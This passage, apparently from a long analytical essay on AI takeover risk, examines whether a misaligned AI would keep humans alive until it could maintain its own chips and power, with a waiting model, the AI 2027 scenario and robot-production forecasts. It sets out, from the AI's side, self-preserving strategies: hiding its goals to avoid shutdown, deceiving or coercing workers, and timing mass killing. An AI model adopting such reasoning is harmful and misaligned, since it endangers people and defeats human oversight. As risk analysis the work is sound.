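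Gradual disempowerment may have no takeover date to count from. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes power that AI systems acquire by paying or trading with people, provided they largely keep their side of the deal. If companies and governments hand over power one contract at a time, and the AI systems do what the contracts require, the handover may never count as a takeover. Greenblatt's estimate of extinction after a takeover would then not cover this case, even if AI ran the world and everyone was dead by 2150.

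## Why an AI that wanted humans gone might keep them working

An AI could run the world and still need people to repair the power lines. If it killed everyone at that stage, it would soon break down. So even an AI that wanted humans gone would have a reason to put off killing them.

AI Impacts made this argument in 2023 in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a reply to Yudkowsky's picture of everyone falling over dead in the same second. (TAI stands for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) The argument goes roughly like this:

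1. AI runs on computer chips, which need electricity and repairs and eventually wear out.
2. People supply all of this. They run the power plants, replace broken parts and make new chips.
3. An AI with long-term goals needs to keep existing, because otherwise nothing will go on pursuing those goals.
4. If it killed everyone before it could replace their work, it would lose its power supply and, in time, its chips.
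5. Killing everyone that early would therefore defeat its own goals, so it should wait.

The chips that AI systems use last about five to seven years, and the supply chain that makes their replacements is one of the most complicated in existence. Only a few companies, in different parts of the world, can do each step. Much of their expertise lies with engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

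An AI wouldn't have to fear death to want to keep running. A machine that cared only about making paperclips would want to keep running for as long as it could make more of them.

### What an AI would need before it could do without people

*Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay by Ajeya Cotra, defines the point at which this dependence ends. Cotra works at the AI evaluation organisation METR and published the essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The AI population she describes includes the AI systems, their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human "suddenly dropped dead".

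To stay switched on without human workers, the AIs would have to operate robots that repaired the power supply and the buildings around the chips. They could run more copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but only up to a point. After that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would also have to find new materials and energy sources, deal with their own pollution, and protect themselves from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

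Cotra's definition depends on what is already in place, not only on what AI systems can do. People might still be running the world's power stations even though an AI was capable of running them all. If everyone then died, the AI might not be able to build the robots it needed before the power failed.

This helps answer a reader of the AI Impacts essay who objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant must already be competent enough to support itself. Killing people and making chips are different skills, and making chips takes far more equipment. The reader also argued that such a capable AI would probably foresee the problem and avoid such an obvious mistake. That supports the case for delay, because an AI that foresaw the problem would wait until it could support itself before killing people.

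Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do a few tasks here and there, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable. An AI might be unsure too. It could then keep people working for some time after it had stopped needing them, just to be safe. (When self-sufficiency might arrive is a separate dispute. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, range from "nearly imminent" to perhaps never.)

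### Objections to the argument

A very capable AI might be able to work out how to do all the jobs it relies on people to do, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of this without trying them. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but most people have such hands and still need a long time to learn a skilled trade. An AI that killed everyone before learning to make chips would be risking its future on skills it had never tested.

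The AI could first practise running industry without people. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, since it is easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors or running its own power grid than that it is lying about its goals. I find this unconvincing because noticing helps only if people object. Cotra expects AI companies and chip-makers to race to automate their own operations because it is faster and cheaper. These companies would then be paying for the AI's practice runs, which would look like ordinary business.

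A commenter on the essay complained that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". Suppose that after killing everyone, an AI ran on 5% of the world's chips at a time and kept the rest as spares. If each batch lasted six years and the spares didn't deteriorate in storage, the chips would last 120 years. The AI would still need electricity and something to swap the chips, but it might not need a chip factory for a long time. The essay is probably right that an AI would be taking a serious risk if it killed everyone today, but the size of that risk depends on preparations that people might not notice.

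### A simple model of waiting

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate an AI's choice between killing everyone now and waiting to do so until it is self-sufficient.

Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the chance that the AI persists if humans vanish now, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance that it persists if they vanish once it is self-sufficient. Let *h* be the yearly risk that someone stops it while it waits, and *T* the number of years it has to wait. The chance that nobody stops it in that time is exp(−*hT*), so if the AI doesn't mind delay for its own sake, waiting is better when

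*p*<sub>1</sub> × exp(−*hT*) > *p*<sub>0</sub>.

The longest worthwhile wait is therefore ln(*p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub>) / *h* years. The table uses 95% for *p*<sub>1</sub>. The last column compares the AI's chances if self-sufficiency is 20 years away.

| Chance of persisting if humans vanish now (*p*<sub>0</sub>) | Yearly risk while waiting (*h*) | Longest wait that pays | Better choice if *T* is 20 years |
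|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 91 years | Wait (35% against 1%) |
| 1% | 50% | about 9 years | Kill now (1% against 0.004%) |
| 50% | 5% | about 13 years | Kill now (50% against 35%) |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 4,550 years | Wait (93% against 1%) |

(Strictly, *h* is a continuous rate. A rate of 5% means a 4.9% chance that someone stops the AI within a year, but a rate of 50% means a 39% chance.)

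In the first row, the AI has almost no chance of managing without people, so it loses very little by waiting, even though someone will probably stop it within the 20 years. In the second row, the risk of waiting is so high that a 1% chance now is better than the tiny chance of lasting 20 years. In the third row, the AI already has an even chance of managing alone, so waiting to become self-sufficient would improve its odds too little to justify the risk.

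The yearly risk, *h*, affects the longest worthwhile wait the most. If *h* is 5%, cutting *p*<sub>0</sub> from 1% to 0.1% lengthens that wait by only 46 years, from 91 to 137. If *p*<sub>0</sub> stays at 1%, cutting *h* from 5% to 0.5% makes the wait ten times as long, about 911 years.

An AI that already controlled the world would face a very low *h*, because nobody could shut it down, so it could wait for centuries. An AI that had not taken over could lower the risk by hiding its goals, since people who discover that an AI is misaligned will often shut it down or modify it, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

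The model leaves out the option of seizing power without killing everyone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) focuses on that option. In its model, an AI can cooperate and collect a reward at each step, risking shutdown each time, or it can accept a loss to "confront" people and remove their ability to shut it down. The greater the chance of a shutdown, the stronger the case for confronting them early.

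This gives an AI a reason to take control quickly, but not to kill people quickly. An AI in the second row of the table would do better to seize power if it could, which would move it to the fourth row. The paper assumes that confrontation always succeeds, and so does not address who would run the power plants afterwards.

A partial takeover might not lower the risk. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online forum post, describes a scenario in which an AI secretly controls one country and builds a robot workforce there. The country would be most vulnerable to attack during construction. The post's guess is that this would take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. So *h* could jump just as the AI neared self-sufficiency, unless it controlled the other countries too.

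### AI 2027

The best-known published example of such a delay is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in April 2025. Kokotajlo is its lead author. It has two endings, and in the one where companies and governments keep racing, events run as follows:

- **Late 2027.** An AI far better than people at every kind of thinking could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug". It works through ordinary politics instead. The authors call December probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future.
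- **2028.** The United States and China set up special economic zones that AI plans and manages. People who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay, and the AI tells them how to build each factory through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories make a million robots a month.
- **2029.** Few people do useful work any more, though many keep up a pretence of it. The AI could already overpower them, but it "waits unusually long" because it wants to be sure of succeeding.
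- **Mid-2030.** The AI kills nearly everyone, and its machines then find the survivors.

The AI needs people's labour only for the early part of the two and a half years between the loss of control and the killing. It waits the rest of the time out of caution. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says in the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the AI has little to lose by waiting, since it knows that people are very unlikely to take back control, and that it wants to be extremely confident that it can survive alone. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggests that the delay depends on how long the AI needs to build physical things, because by then it no longer has to wait to become more intelligent. Lifland broadly agrees, but says he and his co-authors didn't think very much about the exact timing.

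The waiting model leads to a similar conclusion. Once an AI is self-sufficient, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the AI's chance of persisting by a larger proportion than *h*. Going from 95% to 96% is an improvement of about 1%, which makes waiting a bad choice if *h* is 5% but a very good one if *h* is 0.1%.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors considered 2027 one of the most likely years for very advanced AI to arrive, but they never predicted it with confidence. When their scenario, *AI 2027*, came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was 2028. By January 2026 he had moved this to December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the authors' dates about a year and a half earlier. In August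 2026 the project moved them slightly earlier again, and estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

If we stretched the whole scenario to match, the killing would move from mid-2030 to between early 2031 and late 2032. But the evidence so far is mostly about software, so we can't infer much from it about how fast an AI could build factories. The scenario shows what a delay might look like, but it isn't independent evidence that an AI would wait, because its authors already believed that one would.

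### When an AI might not wait

An impatient AI would value success less the later it came. In the model, a yearly discount rate *r* has the same effect as extra risk, so the longest worthwhile wait becomes ln(*p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub>) / (*h* + *r*). With the numbers in the first row of the table, a discount rate of 10% cuts the wait from 91 years to 30. Even an extraordinary rate of 100% leaves a wait of more than four years. Impatience matters much more when the AI already has a good chance of managing alone.

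AI Impacts concedes that an AI without long-term goals would have no particular reason to preserve itself. But such an AI would also have less reason to kill anyone, since the usual argument that an AI would kill everyone is that people would get in the way of its long-term goals. AI Impacts gives murder-suicide as an exception, since it happens among humans and might happen among AIs.

Suppose an AI's only goal is that no humans should exist. As in RAND's analysis, it would need to last until the last person is dead, but no longer. If finding the last survivors took three years, a good stock of chips and fuel might be enough. If it took fifty, the AI would need much of the industry that any other AI would need. So it could act much sooner than an AI with plans for the next million years, but probably not straight away, unless it could be sure of killing everyone at once.

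An AI's dependence on people for repairs could limit how many it kills, whatever its plans. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AI as two interacting populations, in which AI systems sometimes fail and rely on people to restore them. If AI harms people, fewer are left to do the repairs, so the number of working AI systems falls, and so does the harm. In the model, the human population therefore never falls to zero. This result holds only while AI depends entirely on people for repairs, and it seems to require that the human population decline gradually, because if everyone died in a week, the AI systems would break down too late to save anybody.

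Rival AIs would raise *h*. AI 2027 has one dominant American company, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation by Steven Veld, gives it two competitors that are a month behind. The leading AI then can't assume it will still be ahead next year, so it has a strong reason to seize power early or to strike a deal, as the American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027. It has a weaker reason to kill everyone early, because if that destroyed its own power supply, it would gain nothing from destroying its rivals' as well.

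The most worrying exception is an AI that misjudges its chance of lasting without people. Suppose the true chance is 1%, but the AI believes it is 90%. With *h* at 5%, it will think that waiting more than about 13 months is a mistake. It might kill billions of people before finding out that it can't repair electrical transformers without them.

One reader of the AI Impacts essay compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The reader imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which someone told a chatbot-based agent to destroy humanity. This successor seizes enough computers and power to do terrible damage, without thinking through the consequences, and only later finds that it needs maintenance. The reader suspects that an AI could be capable enough to do this before it was capable enough to avoid it. If many AI systems had the means, only one would have to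 make the mistake. If 100 such systems each had an independent 1% chance of making it, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

A failure of this kind would more likely cause mass death than literal extinction, because the AI would probably break down before it found everyone.

### How an AI might keep people working

AI Impacts doubts that an AI could persuade or enslave everyone it needed. The people who keep chips and power grids going live in many countries and have little in common, so persuading them all seems much harder than persuading a small, chosen group.

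An AI with money, or with influence over companies that had money, could keep most workers in the chip supply chain on the job by making sure they were still paid. It wouldn't have to win them over, because the supply chain already runs on strangers who cooperate for pay, and a miner who digs up quartz doesn't ask who will eventually use the chips. In AI 2027, people compete for jobs in the special economic zones.

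Persuasion would matter most with the few people who could stop the project, such as executives and officials. AI 2027 deliberately avoids assuming that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into anything. The AI in its scenario succeeds through lobbying, office politics and good advice to people who already want to believe that it is safe.

Keeping people working would depend largely on their not knowing that they were working for an AI. Cotra thinks AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. The workers might think they were building factories to get rich or to defend their country. That would be partly true, which would make the deception hard to expose.

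An AI could also force people to work. The forum post on robotic infrastructure argues that an AI could rule the world without any robots by enslaving people, and a reader of the AI Impacts essay imagines the AI fitting workers with implants. But forced workers would know the AI was their enemy, and could work slowly, hide mistakes or sabotage the machines. This would be especially hard to detect in jobs where much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. The AI also couldn't kill irreplaceable engineers without harming itself, though it could still threaten their families.

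All of these arrangements are AI-directed human labour, in which people do the physical work while AI makes the decisions. Paying people and keeping them ignorant seem the most likely methods, at least at first, because they give people the least reason to resist and so keep *h* low. An AI might turn to force if people found out what it wanted, or if it had so many robots that it needed only a few human workers.

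### Killing many people and keeping the rest

Under the dependence argument, an AI has a reason to spare only the people it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that it needed one person in ten, including the farmers, doctors and others who keep the workers alive. It could kill about 7.5 billion people and still have 830 million left. Lifland mentions a similar published scenario in which an AI kills many people and protects only the countries that agree to help it.

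An AI that was in no hurry would have good reasons not to kill everyone except the workers it needed. It might not know whom it needed. Suppose its supply chain relied on 1,000 specialities, and it had a 99.9% chance of sparing enough people in each. If these chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 right. The survivors would also have lost most of the people they knew, and would be unlikely to go back to work as normal. If the AI needed human labour for several decades, it would also need children and teachers.

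An AI has a stronger reason to kill some people early if they threaten it. If it faced organised resistance, it might accept some damage to its supply chain to lower *h*. So the danger of mass death before the AI is self-sufficient seems greatest when it can kill on a vast scale but isn't yet secure.

### Whether dependence is a reason for optimism

Some people draw a more hopeful conclusion from AI's dependence on humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker who expects AI to become superintelligent before it can maintain itself. If such an AI brought civilisation down, it would stop working while some people were still alive, so it couldn't end the species.

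The speaker's argument is a good answer to the fear that a reckless AI will cause extinction soon, but it doesn't deal with an AI that understands the same argument. A superintelligent AI would presumably realise that it needed civilisation and keep it going until it had a replacement. After that, the argument gives no reason to expect humans to survive, and even before then it doesn't rule out billions of deaths.

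The time before an AI becomes self-sufficient is useful only if people can still change what happens next. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years but thought human extinction was 10 to 20 years away. On those figures, people could keep living and working for five to 19 years after losing any chance of regaining control.

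Human workers would have some leverage as long as the AI needed them. In principle they could all stop work, or cut the power, which an AI needs constantly and people can live without. But they would have to know that the AI was hostile, coordinate across many countries, and accept a disaster of their own, because the same grid runs their water pumps and hospitals. Their leverage would be greatest at the beginning, when the AI was still behaving well and paying high wages, and would shrink with every job that robots took over.

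## How long AI would depend on human labour

Estimates of how long people would keep that leverage range from a few years to forever. In June 2026 the magazine Asterisk published a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about when AI will become self-sufficient. A self-sufficient AI could keep itself running and growing if everyone died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance at less than 10% within the next 20 years, and thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

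Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within 10 years. The two disagree mainly about robots, factories and the skills of the people who run them.

### Hands, repairs and know-how

Humanoid robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Lee thinks their hands are far behind ours, which are full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robot designs useful quite quickly.

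Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, agrees with Cotra in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Binder points out that some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that a capable mind can do a lot with a crude hand, though many amputees also have a natural hand. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, even if someone had to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

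Reliability may therefore be the more serious problem. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a million-dollar prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns. If each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making spare parts, the robots spend a fifth of their working time on repairs. If each repair takes 120 hours, the robots can't keep themselves going, however many there are.

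Cotra asks whether we should simply extrapolate the trend once good robots exist and production is doubling every year, as people do with solar panels. Lee agrees that costs would then fall predictably, but he thinks reliability is harder to predict. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%. He also describes a small delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago. It worked well and needed no great technical breakthrough, but it still isn't everywhere.

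They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that AI may learn well enough to work out the rest by trial and error.

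Cotra's first answer is more convincing for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable businesses that supply them. When Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised this problem, Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably do the work in those businesses. So her forecast depends on robots that can cope with unfamiliar work, because nobody will train a special machine for every obscure task.

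Some of that work is in awkward places, such as the mines, logging sites, telephone poles and crawl spaces under buildings that Lee mentions. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would still have to be there for the other 1%. A worker in Taiwan can't also do that job, so the number of people an AI needs depends partly on how many separate places it relies on.

Cotra's forecast also allows for AI to stop needing human labour without relying on ordinary robots. A superintelligent AI could direct people and machines to develop tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Their argument about hands and repairs has little bearing on this route, which depends on how quickly a superintelligent AI could invent things. There is no track record to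 judge that by.

### The number of people AI needs

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted them. It is also unclear whether the guess includes the farmers and doctors who keep the other workers alive.

If an AI needed the labour of only 4,000 people, it could kill everyone else and still depend on humans. Humanity would already count as extinct under the forecasting tournament's threshold of 5,000 people.

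Cotra cares about the number of workers for a different reason. An AI would find it very hard to control tens of millions of them against their will. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, it might be able to rely on a small group of people whom it has coerced or who have willingly joined it, and they could be much easier to hide. The workers' bargaining power might not shrink in proportion to their number, since a thousand irreplaceable people could still stop everything by refusing to work, but the AI would have far fewer people to watch.

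Lee doubts that the number of people could fall to thousands while people still did the odd jobs that robots couldn't. Those jobs are spread across too many places. If an AI relied on 10,000 mines, power stations and factories, and each needed five people for the last 1% of the work, the AI would already need 50,000 people.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

People who disagree about when AI will stop needing humans may have different degrees of independence in mind. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three thresholds that can apply to any industry. At adequacy, machines can just barely produce something without people. At parity, an industry would lose more by losing its AI than by losing its people. At supremacy, it would produce more without its people.

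The table illustrates them with invented numbers for an industry that normally produces 100 units a year.

| Stage | Output if the people vanish | Output if the AI vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 20 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 2 |

Farming today fits the first row. Cotra thinks harvests would fall by well over 90% without machinery but by 100% without people, because no tractor ploughs, plants and harvests entirely by itself. Her example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer.

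Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chips, factories and power stations that AI runs on. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and might have reached it already. She expects parity perhaps a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so reaching the same thresholds in production would mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. Lee's objections about repairs and remote sites all apply to this last step.

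Adequacy in AI production matters most for human survival, because an AI that has reached it could outlast us. In the table, killing everyone at that point would still cut output from 100 units to 1. But if the remaining industry doubled every year, output would be back to 100 in less than seven years, a small delay for an AI with plans for the next million years. An AI that wanted humans gone might therefore act long before people became useless to it.

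AI could also reach adequacy without anyone noticing because, as Cotra points out, nobody would bother to hand an industry over to machines that could barely run it.

### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes three stages of industrial growth once AI can do most mental work. In the first, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and microphones they wear and advising them in real time. This might double the output of the average worker. Better planning might triple the output of the average firm, and the number of manual workers might double as people lose office jobs. Together, these gains multiply to a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

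This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin early. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. During this stage AI would depend on human physical labour just as much as before, even if it no longer needed people's mental work.

People can work only so fast, so in the next stage robots gradually take over the physical jobs, including making robots. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make more factories, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and Forethought takes days or weeks as a rough limit on how fast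 machines could double.

For the early robot factories, it estimates a doubling time of about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. It gets there in two ways:

- American manufacturing produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment each year. If all of that went into new buildings and equipment, they would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
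- A robot that worked day and night, at twice the pace of an average worker, could do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly raises this to one or two years, and cheaper mental labour brings it back down to about one.

Both calculations assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies, which is much of what Cotra and Lee disagree about. Forethought is also less precise than its headline figure suggests, concluding in an appendix that the first doublings might take "a few years".

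How long AI would depend on human labour varies greatly with whether the number of capable robots doubles every year or every six years. Suppose 20,000 robots can do a person's physical work and AI needs 20 million. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, which would take about 10 years at one year per doubling and about 60 at six. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are about as far apart.

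But robots should become easier to make as factories gain experience. Forethought thinks the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The next table shows how long ten doublings would take if the growth rate rose in steps.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|
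| It never does | 10 years | 60 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 45 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 12 years |

The calculation starts once 20,000 capable robots exist, so it excludes any years spent inventing them. It also ignores breakdowns and assumes that mines, power stations and chip factories can grow as fast as the number of robots. On the other hand, a robot that worked three shifts a day could replace three people, which would cut the number of robots needed by two-thirds and save about one and a half doublings. The six-year figure is also a poor guide to a world with high demand for robots, because it comes from a period when most robots could do only a few simple things.

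### An economy that copies itself

Binder studies the same question using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

In an economy without workers, every industry's output has three possible uses if nobody consumes anything. Other industries use it up as materials, it replaces equipment that has worn out, or it adds to the stock of equipment. If the whole economy grows at a rate *g*, then for every product

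output = materials used up + replacements + *g* × (equipment in place).

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate at which all the industries can satisfy this together. Binder applies von Neumann's method to the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and adds the cost of the robots and chips that would replace workers. The resulting economy doubles its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the growth rate, because they are a small part of what such an economy produces.

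Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output and gave the rest to people. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output, and because extra machines are of little use without extra workers.

Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and few robots. Binder thinks total output would take several years to double even if AGI arrived tomorrow. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year in a similar time. Companies might hire more factory workers during this boom, so AI's dependence on people could increase before it fell.

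The estimate is a good answer to anyone who thinks factories can't multiply that fast. It doesn't help much with the date, because it assumes AI that can do all the work. One commenter on Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thinks the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. Production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose jobs had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. The last 5% of tasks is therefore a minor obstacle to economic growth but a decisive one for an AI that wants to kill everyone, because even an economy 20 times the size of today's could stop without the people who did those tasks. So Binder could be right about explosive growth, and Lee could also be right that AI will need people for decades.

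### Rebuilding from a few chips

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks an AI might need far less than a working economy. In his scenario, everyone has died and one AI remains, as clever as von Neumann and running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres. Each new chip could run another copy of the AI, and the robots could repair one another and build more robots from scrap.

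Going from one copy to a million takes 20 doublings, which is five years if each takes three months and 20 years if each takes a year. Byrnes thinks the AI would have time for this. Solar panels can last 30 years, chips might last decades if the AI kept them clean and cool, and there could be hundreds of millions of chips to find. Eventually the AI would need to make its own chips. Byrnes expects that it could use much simpler methods than today's chip-makers do, because it would not have to keep costs down. It could fill enormous warehouses with slow machines that are easy to build.

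A critic replied that modern industry is fragile and everything in it depends on long supply chains. Power stations would fail within weeks, and without electricity the AI couldn't repair anything. The critic had guessed that an AI which took over before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to recover. Byrnes answered that his example includes solar panels so that the AI doesn't need the power grid. Many home systems shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful engineer could rewire them. The critic then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though slowly and with great difficulty.

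So the supply-chain objection works only against an AI that hasn't prepared to run without the grid. Byrnes's argument relies more heavily on the assumption that one chip can run a mind as capable as a brilliant human. If each copy needed a thousand chips working together, along with their cooling and power, starting with two robots would be much harder. The robots must also be good enough to repair each other from the beginning, or they will break down before the AI can replace them.

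If Byrnes is right, AI could reach bare adequacy without any automated mines or factories. It might then stop depending on human labour years before the jobs and machines on Cotra's map were close to fully automated.

### Robots in late 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly. Companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports just over 13,000 for all of 2025. Counts differ, partly because analysts define humanoids differently. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 for the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint's figures imply about 22,500.

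Most of these robots don't do the work that keeps an AI running. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of shipments were for entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Another 19% were for service and guidance roles, for example in shops. At most about a fifth were for everything else, including factories. There are now well over 20,000 humanoids, but the number that could do the job of a factory worker or an electrician may still be close to zero.

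If the robots were good enough, there might soon be enough of them. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts that humanoid shipments will exceed 510,000 a year by 2030. If shipments grow from about 60,000 in 2026 to 510,000 in 2030 and keep growing at the same rate, the world's stock of humanoids will pass 20 million in 2036. This holds even if each robot lasts only three years, because most of them will be new. Judged only by the number of robots, Cotra's 10 years looks reasonable.

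Production could grow faster than that. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that robots become very useful and demand soars at the end of 2027. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears, which slow a motor down so that it can move a heavy limb. Current gear production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every suitable gear went into them.

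Such a boom would rely heavily on people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, not counting those who make the parts. Humanoid production has recently been doubling about every six months, but they warn against reading much into this growth because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

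Ordinary factory robots are far more numerous, but their number is growing far more slowly. There were 5 million in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate their number doubles about every eight years, even slower than Forethought's six-year doubling time. China installed 354,000 in 2025, 59% of all installations worldwide, and Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports a forecast of only 5 to 10% average annual growth there until 2029.

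These figures fit Lee's picture better. Companies buy specialised machines that do most of a job cheaply, and keep people to carry parts and fix breakdowns. AgiBot, which makes many of the new humanoids, is also cautious about what large numbers prove. It had built 20,000 by September 2026, but told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a working prototype and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

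### What would settle the dispute

Cotra and Lee would both track the number of humanoid robots and what they can do. Cotra would also measure how good their hands are, while Lee would focus on cost and ease of repair. Useful figures would include the average time between breakdowns, the hours of labour each repair takes, and the share of robots that buyers use for ordinary physical work. If robots soon worked for months without attention and repaired one another, Lee's main objection would be much weaker. If production passed a million a year but most robots still performed in shows, Cotra's forecast would look too early.

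Cotra and Lee would interpret specialised robots differently. Cotra sees any machine that takes over part of the work as progress towards AI self-sufficiency. Lee thinks that if robotics advanced rapidly but companies made few humanoids, people would probably remain essential for the last few per cent of each job.

Counting the people AI needs would help to resolve this. Cotra wants someone to map the whole system that produces AI, from mines to power stations to chip factories, and record what people and machines do at each step. Researchers could repeat the count every year. A fall from 30 million people to 3 million would show that automation was removing whole jobs, not just making workers more productive. If output rose tenfold while the number stayed at 30 million, AI would have become much more powerful without becoming any less dependent on human labour.

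A count based on job descriptions could miss the rare problems that only an experienced person can fix. A more direct test would be to keep everyone out of an automated power station or chip factory and see how long it ran and what stopped it. The test would need to last for months, because a plant that runs unattended for a week may still fail within a year. The plant's suppliers would have to run without people too, or people elsewhere would still be doing some of the work. But the test would also give practice to an AI that was waiting until it could do without people.

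## What might happen to people once AI no longer needs them

An AI that could run the mines, power stations and chip factories by itself would have one less reason to keep people alive, but that alone would not give it a reason to kill them. It might leave them alive for years. Whether it eventually killed them would depend on how much use it had for the space they occupy and whether it valued them for their own sake.

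Some writers think everyone would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power and no longer needed human labour. Others expect a great many deaths but think some people would probably survive.

### Why indifference could be enough

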